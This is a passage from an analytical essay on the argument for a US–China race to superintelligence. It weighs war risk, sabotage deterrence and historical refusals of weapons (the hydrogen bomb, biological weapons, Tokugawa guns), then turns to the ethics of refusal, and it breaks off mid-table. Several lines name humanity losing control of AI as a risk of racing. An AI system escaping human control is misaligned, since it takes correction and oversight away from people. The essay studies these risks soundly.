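They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spend time on safety. In addition, if Chinese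 spies can steal the research, the American lead will not last, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Players in a war game don't face the consequences, so this is weak evidence about what a government would do. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

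A growing lead is most dangerous to the leader just before it becomes decisive, because that is when an attack by a rival would do the most to prevent domination. Suppose an attack would cut the leader's chance of achieving domination from 20% to 10% but carry a 10% chance of nuclear war. The attack makes sense only if nuclear war is less bad than domination. If the leader is close to success and an attack with the same risk of war would cut its chance from 80% to 20%, the attack makes sense unless nuclear war is at least six times as bad as domination.

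A race could also make war more likely even if no one deliberately attacks AI projects. Rendall and his co-authors worry that governments will hand more nuclear decisions to machines to save time. They also note that officials can count missiles but can't easily measure AI, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. They say a race carries what they call a triple risk: war, the United States losing the race, and humanity losing control of AI.

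In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang outlined how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. If each side can stop the other's project, neither can win by racing alone, and the main temptation to race disappears.

Mutual sabotage works only if each side can see a dangerous project in time, can stop it, and is willing to risk retaliation. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that it probably won't work. The doubts about preventive war also apply here. A threat to stop a rival's data centre deters the rival only if the country making it would risk war, and such a country might start a war by misreading an ordinary commercial project.

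*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they both cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

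### Should the most careful side lead?

Supporters of the race argument reasonably reply that if someone is going to build a dangerous technology, it is better for the most careful developer to get there first. Suppose a reckless rival would run a 40% risk of catastrophe, a careful country would run 10%, and only the winner's system is dangerous. If the careful country stays out, the risk is 40%. If it enters with an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 25%, so refusing would make everyone less safe, including the country that refuses.

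The model by Armstrong and his co-authors offers some support for this reply. When everyone's skill is public, a leader can take more care as its lead grows, which is close to Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead leaves time for safety. But in the model, the lead comes from chance. A country that has to race for its lead may already have cut corners and sped up its rival by the time it gets ahead.

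The reply fails if entering the race adds enough danger. If the two countries' risks are separate, the total risk after the careful country enters is 46%, more than the 40% from the rival alone. If only the winner's system is dangerous but the contest makes both sides hurry, raising their risks to 30% and 60%, the total risk is 45%. Each country also tends to think it is the careful one, and if both are wrong, neither makes anyone safer by entering.

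Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. They argue that it makes catastrophe more likely, because it increases nuclear instability and makes technical safety research less likely to succeed, and that winning may be worth less than supporters of racing believe. They think cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, can reduce the danger of an enemy gaining a decisive advantage with much less risk than racing.

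That conclusion depends on whether these alternatives are available. Cooperation clearly beats racing if China would slow down in return, but if China is committed to racing, cooperation may fail and leave the United States with untested deterrence measures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that there are other ways to respond to a dangerous rival, but they need evidence about the rival to show that racing is always the worst.

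Their later paper with Rendall questions whether a leader would use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States could get far ahead without provoking an attack, and would then slow down and persuade or force China to accept safety rules. Rendall and his co-authors reply that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would share human aims. A safety-minded company may not get to decide how to use the lead if its government is careless.

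A careful country can also make its rival safer without winning the race. No government wants a rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. If publishing safety methods cut the reckless rival's risk from 40% to 20%, the careful country would reduce the danger more by publishing than by entering the race. The rival would have to adopt these methods, and is more likely to if they don't slow its work much. Safety research also does not protect against a hostile rival that builds the technology successfully, so a country that relies on it still needs another defence.

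## What happened when states refused a technology?

A few governments have had to decide whether to refuse a weapon that others might build. In 1949 leading American scientists advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, and President Truman overruled them. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. According to a popular story, Japan gave up guns for more than two hundred years. How safe refusal was, or would have been, depended on which stages of the technology the state refused, what its rivals did and what other protection it kept.

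### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several American scientists and politicians called for developing a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. This weapon, which they called the Super, would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and might release 1,000 times as much energy as the bombs of 1945. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, described their reasoning in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). They argued that the Soviets were bound to succeed eventually, so an America without the Super would at best be a second-class power and at worst would have surrendered.

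The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, for their opinion on the hydrogen bomb. The eight members who met on 29 and 30 October all declined to endorse a high-priority programme, even though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he disliked the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

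The committee wanted more uranium and plutonium, more atomic bombs for battlefield use, and work on "boosters", which use a small amount of fusion to make an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient. It objected only to the Super, and mainly to building it. Theoretical work could continue, but the members thought the only way to find out whether a design would work was to build and explode it. A country that refused to build the Super would therefore not know whether it was possible.

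Six of the eight wanted an unqualified commitment never to produce the hydrogen bomb. They thought the danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage, that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide, and that American restraint could set an example. They also wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building the bomb, and that if the Soviets ever used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb.

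The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. Their proposal was closer to conditional refusal than the majority's, which was unilateral, though Fermi and Rabi did not say what the United States should do if Moscow declined.

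Both groups relied on the existing atomic stockpile, which contradicts the race argument's premise that only the technology itself can provide protection. A rough calculation supports them. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as its energy to the power of two-thirds. A 10-megaton hydrogen bomb releases 500 times as much energy as a 20-kiloton bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki, but destroys only about 63 times the area. So 20 hydrogen bombs would do about as much damage as 1,260 of the smaller bombs. The United States had fewer than 200 atomic bombs in 1949, but by 1955 it had about 3,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had about 200.

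On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. He reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. His conclusion follows only if the country would have been unsafe without the bomb, which the committee had denied.

The tests that followed were close together.

| Date | Country | What it tested | Energy released |
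|---|---|---|---|
| **1 November 1952** | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen device, far too heavy to be a practical weapon | 10 megatons |
| **November 1952** | United States | "King", a very large ordinary atomic bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| **12 August 1953** | Soviet Union | A bomb that used some fusion, with a design that could not grow much larger | About 0.4 megatons |
| **1 March 1954** | United States | "Bravo", a hydrogen bomb that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft | 15 megatons |
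| **November 1955** | Soviet Union | The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb | A few megatons at most |

### Could the United States have waited?

In an article that he expanded into a book in 1976, York asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. He assumed that the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs, and that the Soviet test of August 1953 would have provoked an American crash programme. The Americans took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At the same pace, a programme that began in August 1953 would have produced a hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1956. York thought it might have come as early as September 1955, because the designers would have had faster computers and the results of the booster tests.

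In what he called the worst plausible alternative, the Soviets still test their hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they really did. The United States would then have been between two months ahead and five months behind. Going from a first test to a large number of usable weapons usually takes years, so a five-month gap would have made little difference. In the meantime, the Americans would have had the King bomb, which was about as powerful as the Soviet bomb of 1953. The physicist Hans Bethe had first proposed King as a substitute for the Super.

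York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958. Without Mike, they would have had no proof that a much better design existed and no fallout from it to study. An article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that Mike's debris may have revealed the essential secret, that the fusion fuel had burned under strong compression. British scientists did learn this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Soviet scientists later said that they had bungled their own analysis of Mike, so they may not have learned the secret that way. But they still knew from Mike that a 10-megaton explosion was possible and, as with Hiroshima, that knowledge was useful in itself.

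York also described a better outcome, in which neither side would have found the design until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. Both were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, and they might have agreed to do without the weapon. York thought the chance of this was well below 50 percent but worth a small risk.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick, or as a sign of weakness or stupidity. The timing supports him, since both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. The Soviet Union would probably have gone ahead whatever the United States did, so the majority's hope of leading by example looks naive. But this does not undermine York's main argument, because he assumed that the Soviets would go ahead.

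A more serious problem is that York's timetable depends on a lucky warning. The Americans learned from the Soviet test of August 1953 that their rival was working on fusion, but the test did not give the Soviets a decisive weapon. Suppose the Soviets had instead gone straight to a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If an American programme had started then and taken 25 to 33 months, the range implied by York's dates, it would have finished between December 1957 and August 1958. The United States would have been two to three years behind rather than five months. Nobody in 1950 could have known that the Soviets would test a halfway design first.

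York also had to assume that someone would make the crucial invention on time. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the design in 1951, during the final calculations for a fusion test that was part of the American response to the Soviet atomic bomb. If the government had not ordered that work, the idea might have come much later. The Soviets and the British reached similar designs within a few years, which suggests that the idea was not so hard to find, but the British had clues from Soviet fallout and the Soviets may have had them from American fallout.

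Some people also think the hydrogen bomb did good that would have been lost by waiting. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* credits it with containing Soviet ambitions. It is hard to tell how much the hydrogen bomb contributed, though, because the United States would have had thousands of atomic bombs without it. A short Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb might have frightened American allies. But the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 had won few concessions from a Soviet Union with no nuclear weapons, so the Soviet one would probably have won fewer from a country with a large atomic stockpile.

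York was therefore probably right that the United States would have survived waiting, though he made waiting sound safer than it could have looked in 1950. In the preface to his book, which Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes, he wrote that American policy had sped up the arms race more than American security required. Going ahead also did harm, since Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected and its fallout contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

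### Biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons after building them for 25 years. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, a study by Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, describes an arsenal that included lethal and incapacitating germs, toxins, and two fungi for destroying wheat and rice. The germs did not keep for long, so the army replaced them every year. The lethal weapons were meant to deter a biological attack with the threat of retaliation in kind.

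On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. It would no longer build, deploy or use them, and it would confine its research to defence. He added toxins to the ban the following February. According to Milton Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

One official argument was that biological weapons had little military use. Germs take days to make people ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and an army may have to occupy the land it has infected. Nixon also thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. He told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would reply with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

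Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* offers a less flattering explanation for Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. Secret American field trials had shown that these weapons could kill on an enormous scale. Defence planners may have feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and the renunciation may have been meant to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons were not worth having. Nixon was also under heavy criticism for the use of herbicides in Vietnam, and renouncing biological weapons let him answer some of it while keeping the herbicides.

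Under both explanations, the United States had a good deal to gain if nobody developed the weapon, whatever it thought of the ethics. It was already the strongest country in conventional and nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from a cheap weapon that anyone could copy.

Britain, which had also given up its programme, then proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections.

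The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that Soviet leaders decided to build a large new programme around the latest discoveries in biotechnology at about the time Nixon was closing the American one. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover, many of them in a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat.

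In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. American intelligence suspected this early on, but the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. They described work on antibiotic-resistant plague, and Alibek said that the Soviet Union had prepared to load smallpox onto missiles.

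The Soviets may have cheated partly because they thought the Americans were cheating. In the late 1960s, the United States ran a secret deception campaign that falsely implied it had a hidden biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Soviet officials appear to have raised anthrax production because of this false belief, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). If so, they were racing against a programme that no longer existed, much as the Manhattan Project had raced against a German bomb.

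Soviet leaders wrongly believed that the United States was still running a secret biological weapons programme, but they had some grounds for it. In 1975 American senators learned that a CIA scientist had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. Soviet leaders had no way to inspect American laboratories, and since they were hiding a large programme of their own, they would have found it easy to imagine that the United States was doing the same. But the new biotechnology gave them a reason to go ahead even if they had believed Nixon, so better evidence of American restraint might have made the Soviet programme smaller without preventing it.

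### Was the refusal rational although the rival cheated?

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons did not depend on Soviet restraint. If it had, the Soviets' cheating would have made it a mistake. He announced it more than two years before the convention and asked Moscow for nothing in return. If his reasons were sound, giving up the weapons was a dominant strategy for the United States, meaning it was the better choice whether or not the Soviets cheated.

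The Soviet biological weapons programme threatened Americans, but an American arsenal could have protected them only by deterring an attack, and nuclear weapons already supplied most of that deterrence. Nixon's decision left the United States free to develop vaccines, drugs and early detection, which protect people from disease. Suppose the threat of nuclear retaliation left a 1% chance of a Soviet biological attack over twenty years, and adding the threat of biological retaliation would have cut it to 0.9%. The arsenal would have made Americans less safe overall if it raised the chance of an equally bad attack by a third country by more than 0.1 percentage points, for example by showing others how to make the weapons. The risk of an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk would also count against it.

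Nuclear deterrence is weak against a biological attacker who stays hidden, because an outbreak can look natural. A threat to retaliate with biological weapons has the same weakness, since the victim would still need to identify the attacker.

The better criticism is that a country learns less about what a weapon can do once it stops making it. For nearly two decades the Soviets were designing diseases that American doctors might not have been able to treat, and the Americans did not know which ones to prepare for. Defensive research reduces this problem, but a suspicious rival may mistake it for a weapons program, because making a dangerous strain to test a vaccine is much the same work as making one for a weapon.

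So it was rational to refuse the weapons, but it would not have been rational to assume that the Soviets had stopped. This case is weak evidence about states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, because they would have had far less to deter a cheat with. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the position in Russia "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" because parts of the old programme may still exist inside closed military institutes.

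### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Noel Perrin, a professor of English, told the best-known story of a successful refusal in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths copied and improved them, and by 1575 armies with guns were beating armies with swords. After 1637, the Japanese turned away from firearms for over two centuries, until an American fleet arrived. On Perrin's account, they had found that guns increased killing and diminished people. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin offered it as a model for controlling nuclear weapons, in a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces.

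Japanese historians reject the central claim that Japan gave up guns. In *Giving Up the Gun?*, Enomoto (2018) reports that guns were common throughout the period, especially in villages, where farmers used them against deer and boar. In 1687 peasants in the Matsumoto domain, one of the territories that made up Japan, owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors owned 200. Farmers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. After a major uprising in 1637 and 1638, the lord of one rebel area confiscated 324 guns from the survivors, and the next lord gave them back.

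Perrin was closer to the truth about making guns than about owning them. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, licensed gun-making and paid smiths in Nagahama a stipend whether or not they produced anything. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) reports that the gunsmiths of Sakai made nearly 3,900 guns in 1653 but no more than a few hundred a year by about 1700. Japan still had perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns, but most were old. The Japanese had known since 1643 about the flintlock, which was more convenient because it needed no burning cord, but they never adopted it.

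Historians disagree about why gun development stopped. Peace had removed most of the demand, but *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who thinks the government ended development deliberately. Both causes probably mattered. The shoguns' motive was political, since they wanted to stop regional lords from arming for another civil war. Few of them seem to have had ethical objections to the gun, and some were proud of their marksmanship.

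The Tokugawa kept using the guns they had but refused to build better ones, or at least to let anyone else build them. The lords were rivals, but they did not live under anarchy. A ruler above them could punish whoever cheated, and he kept their wives and heirs in his capital as hostages. Foreign rivals were far away and mostly uninterested, so Japan was like a tribe in Schmookler's parable that lived out of reach of the others.

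Enomoto describes a more interesting refusal inside Japan than the one Perrin imagined. Peasants often protested against their lords, and although both sides had guns, they seldom shot at each other. Villagers fired guns as signals during protests, and by the middle of the eighteenth century the shogunate generally forbade lords to shoot at protesters who had not used guns themselves. Each side kept its guns but refused to use them against the other on the condition that the other did the same, and for most of the period this restraint held. Each side could see at once if the other broke it, and a lord who did so risked losing his legitimacy and angering the shogun.

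### When the outsiders came

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships, two of them steamships, into the bay below the shogun's capital and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had nothing that could stop them. It signed a treaty the next year, and in 1858 it accepted treaties with five Western powers that limited its control over its tariffs and let foreigners in Japan be tried in their own countries' courts. It did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911.

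The shogunate had plenty of warning. Galindo García notes that the scholar Aizawa Seishisai urged Japan to adopt foreign weapons in 1825, 28 years before Perry arrived, and that another adviser, Sakuma Shōzan, reported in 1842 that the capital's coastal defences were poor. By then Britain was defeating China in the Opium War. But the shogunate was short of money, and it feared that the lords would turn on it if it let them modernise their armies.

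The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū fought Western fleets and lost. They then bought modern rifles, reorganised their troops and led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of Japan, concludes that the new weapons and army reforms helped speed the shogunate's collapse.

Perry's advantage came from steam engines, heavy artillery and the industry behind them, which Japan would have lacked even if it had gone on making thousands of matchlocks a year, so gun control alone does not explain Japan's weakness. Japan's strict limits on foreign trade and contact were a larger refusal, and they delayed the arrival of new methods. Japan was still not conquered. It had skilled craftsmen, a capable administration and a position far from the Western powers, which were busy with wars elsewhere.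 It caught up fast enough to defeat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

The policy gave the Tokugawa more than two hundred years of peace and power, longer than most governments plan for or last. It also led to the fall of their regime and the loss of some of Japan's independence for half a century. Whether the refusal was rational depends on whether one judges it by its benefit to the shogun of 1650 or its harm to the shogun of 1853.

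### What such cases can prove

People who make the race argument often claim that any group that refuses a powerful technology will not survive. The American renunciation of biological weapons is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute that claim. Showing that refusal is usually safe takes much more evidence. The hydrogen bomb adds little, because the United States never refused it, and York's evidence is an informed guess about what would have happened if it had.

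The technologies that states refuse are also a biased sample, because governments find it easiest to give up weapons they don't need. In the invented example below, states could refuse any of 100 technologies, 20 of which are decisive in war.

| | Decisive technologies | Less useful technologies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Available** | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| **Refused** | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| **Refusals that ended in disaster** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
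| **Share of refusals that ended in disaster** | 50% | 2.5% | 5% |

A historian who looked at all 42 refusals would conclude that refusing is safe 95% of the time, but a government deciding whether to refuse a decisive weapon would face an even chance of disaster if it refused. Biological weapons are probably not decisive, at least for a country that has nuclear weapons. Guns are decisive, but the Tokugawa never gave them up.

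Some societies that refused a technology may also be missing from the historical record. Suppose 100 societies refuse a weapon and 30 of them are conquered as a result, but the conquerors leave no record that 25 of those 30 had refused it. Historians will find 75 refusers, of which five were conquered, and put the risk of conquest at about 7% when it was really 30%.

Other gaps in the record make refusal look worse than it was. Many conquered peoples lacked modern weapons because they could not make or buy them, and counting them as refusers exaggerates the danger of choosing to abstain. Successful refusals are also easy to overlook, because historians have little to write about when every country quietly decides against a weapon. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, so the historical cases can't show reliably how often states that refused a technology survived.

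These cases are more useful for showing what kept a refuser safe. The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, and it could perhaps have waited to build the hydrogen bomb because it already had atomic bombs. Japan could neglect its guns as long as distance protected it. A harder test is a state that neglects an important weapon despite having a strong enemy next door and few other means of defense.

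Mamluk Egypt comes close to being an example of a state that fell because it refused a weapon. Its ruling class were horsemen who used cannon in sieges but thought handguns beneath them and left these mostly to low-status troops. In 1516 and 1517 the neighbouring Ottomans, whose infantry carried handguns, defeated the Mamluks in two battles and took over their state. The historian David Ayalon blamed the defeat on the horsemen's contempt for firearms. Later historians give more weight to the size of the Ottoman army and to the Mamluk governor who changed sides during the first battle, so the case does not prove that refusing the gun was fatal. But the Mamluks lacked the ocean that gave Japan decades to catch up.

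## Does the need to survive override ethical objections?

Even if all the factual premises of the race argument are true, a group may set aside its ethical objections only if survival outranks them. Some people defend this last premise by arguing that refusing achieves nothing, because someone else will do the work anyway, and others by arguing that no principle is worth a nation's destruction.

### If we do not, someone else will

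In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. As the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells it, an older chemist offers George a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George opposes such research. The older chemist is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the job would go to a chemist with no scruples, who would work with more zeal.

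If the other chemist would finish a new weapon in three years and George would take five, George can delay it by two years if he accepts the job. Someone who judges actions only by their results should therefore tell him to take it. Williams doubted that this was right. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he objected that such reasoning makes people responsible for what others do as well as for what they do. It also requires George to give up a conviction central to his life whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

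Jonathan Glover took the other side in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He judged acts by their results, so he thought doing the work was not wrong if refusing would change nothing. A person who refuses anyway protects their own moral integrity but may leave other people worse off. Glover admired people who refuse to take part in evil, but he thought admiring someone's character does not settle whether they made the right choice.

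Glover also thought the excuse was true less often than it seems. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do something useful instead. Refusing on principle makes the work a little less respectable among colleagues and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job in order to work slowly has to deceive everyone in the laboratory, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life. Refusals can also build on each other, which he called a spiral. But he admitted that these effects may not be enough for an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects, which is close to George's position.

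A related excuse is that one person's part in a big project is too small to matter. Glover answered with a story about 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later, troubled by their consciences, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before, and each bandit has still done a hundredth of the harm. Likewise, an engineer who designs one valve for a weapon can't escape responsibility because the part is small.

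The excuse that someone else would do the job is harder to answer, because it can be true of every person who uses it. If a laboratory needs 100 specialists and 120 people are qualified, each of the 100 who take the jobs can truthfully say that a replacement was available, even though together they built the weapon. But if 21 of the 120 refuse, a post stays empty. Someone who sees a 10% chance that at least 20 others will refuse therefore has a 10% chance of leaving a post empty by refusing too. That chance falls as more people believe the excuse, because fewer of them refuse.

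Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, compares the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway to that of a thief who takes money from an unconscious man's hand because the next passer-by would have taken it. No court would acquit the thief. The comparison is a good answer to someone who wants to escape blame for a weapon they were happy to build, but it applies less well to George, who would take the job to slow the work down.

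The excuse that someone else will do it anyway is weaker for countries than for chemists like George. One person will hold the job whether or not George accepts it, but a country that builds the same weapon as its rival creates a second arsenal. That arsenal might deter the rival or make war more likely, but it is hard to believe that it makes no difference. A government that uses this excuse still has to show that going without the weapon would be too dangerous.

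### What Rotblat's refusal achieved

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project for a reason very like the race argument, and left when the German threat faded. In a 1985 article that Miller (2005) quotes, he recalled convincing himself that the only way to stop Germany from using an atomic bomb was to have one and threaten to retaliate. He never expected the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany.

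In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Hitler. But he stayed until late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

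Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, and secrecy prevented the wider effects Glover hoped for. The project's security chief forbade him to discuss his reasons, so he and James Chadwick, who led the British team, agreed to say Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. The real reason became public only with the 1985 article, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Rotblat's refusal mattered more for what he did afterwards, when he moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists worried about nuclear weapons.

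Wellerstein also reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues Rotblat was partly pushed out. The British were in a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists, and it suited Chadwick to remove Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen. For some years after the war, Rotblat also taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. None of this makes his objection insincere, but leaving was easier for him than it would have been for George.

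Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about working on the bomb. Those who had scruples most often said they stayed out of curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The argument about American lives was serious, but the scientists had originally accepted the work to protect the world from a German bomb. Few seem to have asked whether they would have started it to shorten a war the Allies were already winning.

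### Supreme emergency

Realists, who hold that states in anarchy must put their own security first, object to refusing a technology on principle. Hans Morgenthau, a prominent realist, argued that a person may choose to die for a principle, but a government may not make that choice for the people in its care. On this view, a president who keeps to a principle while an enemy conquers the country makes millions of others suffer for it.

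Schummer rejects this reasoning. He argues that morality is impartial, so a moral duty to one's own nation is a contradiction in terms. This goes too far, because an impartial observer can approve of parents who put their own children first and governments that put their own citizens first. But such duties have limits. A mother who may spend all her money on a sick child still may not take a stranger's kidney to save the child.

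In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1977) agreed with the realists that leaders "cannot sacrifice their countrymen". But he allowed governments to violate the rights of innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, beyond an ordinary military defeat, and the country must have no other way to avert it.

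Walzer thought Britain met these conditions from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. A Nazi victory looked close, its consequences would have been immeasurably awful, and bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany. Only a third of the bombers that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it, so in practice they could hit nothing smaller than a city. Walzer concluded that British leaders could choose to bomb German cities, although the bombing was still a crime and they had to accept the guilt. By July 1942, Churchill was saying that Soviet and American strength had opened other ways to win. The bombing continued until 1945 and killed about 300,000 Germans. Most of the civilians among them died after the emergency had passed, and Walzer condemned those killings.

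Leaders are likely to declare a "supreme emergency" too early. Churchill used the phrase in 1939, before the British and French armies had fought a battle, when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's iron ore. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, Germany invaded Norway the next day, and the ore kept flowing. Walzer called the mining an act of expediency.

Leaders can also be wrong about what their citizens want. Churchill said that Londoners would overwhelmingly vote to bomb German cities rather than agree to a mutual ban. In a 1941 poll, only 45% of people in central London wanted reprisals, compared with about three-quarters in some rural areas that had barely been bombed.

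A long technology race will seldom meet Walzer's tests, because the danger is usually years away and the country has other ways to protect itself. But his test of imminence needs adjusting for weapons that take years to develop. No German bomb was imminent in 1942, and if the Allies had waited until one was, they would have started too late. A better test is whether the country could wait and still build its own weapon in time. As long as it could, no emergency justifies setting its objections aside. Even when it can no longer wait, the danger justifies only researching and building the weapon, not using it.

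Walzer's own view of nuclear weapons is the best reply to this. He thought the nuclear standoff had made supreme emergency permanent, and he reluctantly accepted the threat to destroy cities as a way to live with it. Someone who expects superintelligence to give its first owner control of the world could make the same argument about AI. But Walzer was responding to weapons that already existed, and he accepted the threat only because he saw no practical alternative. A supporter of the race argument would have to show that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons and that there is no practical alternative to racing.

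An emergency can also end while the technology remains. *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, an article in Philosophy Now, makes this point about weapons designers, citing Leo Szilard, who spent years promoting the research that led to the atomic bomb. Walzer thought the atomic scientists' emergency ended in November 1944, with the news about the German programme. By then they had nearly finished the bomb, and the politicians who controlled it used it against Japan, which in Walzer's view had never posed a comparable threat. A government that builds a weapon to survive one enemy also leaves that weapon to its successors.

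Walzer designed his tests for the deliberate killing of innocent people. Many objections to new technologies concern smaller wrongs, such as a loss of privacy or a risk to volunteers, and a smaller danger can justify those wrongs.

### What has to survive?

"Survival" can mean at least four different things, and losing one does not mean losing the others.

| What is at stake | What losing it means | Example |
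|---|---|---|
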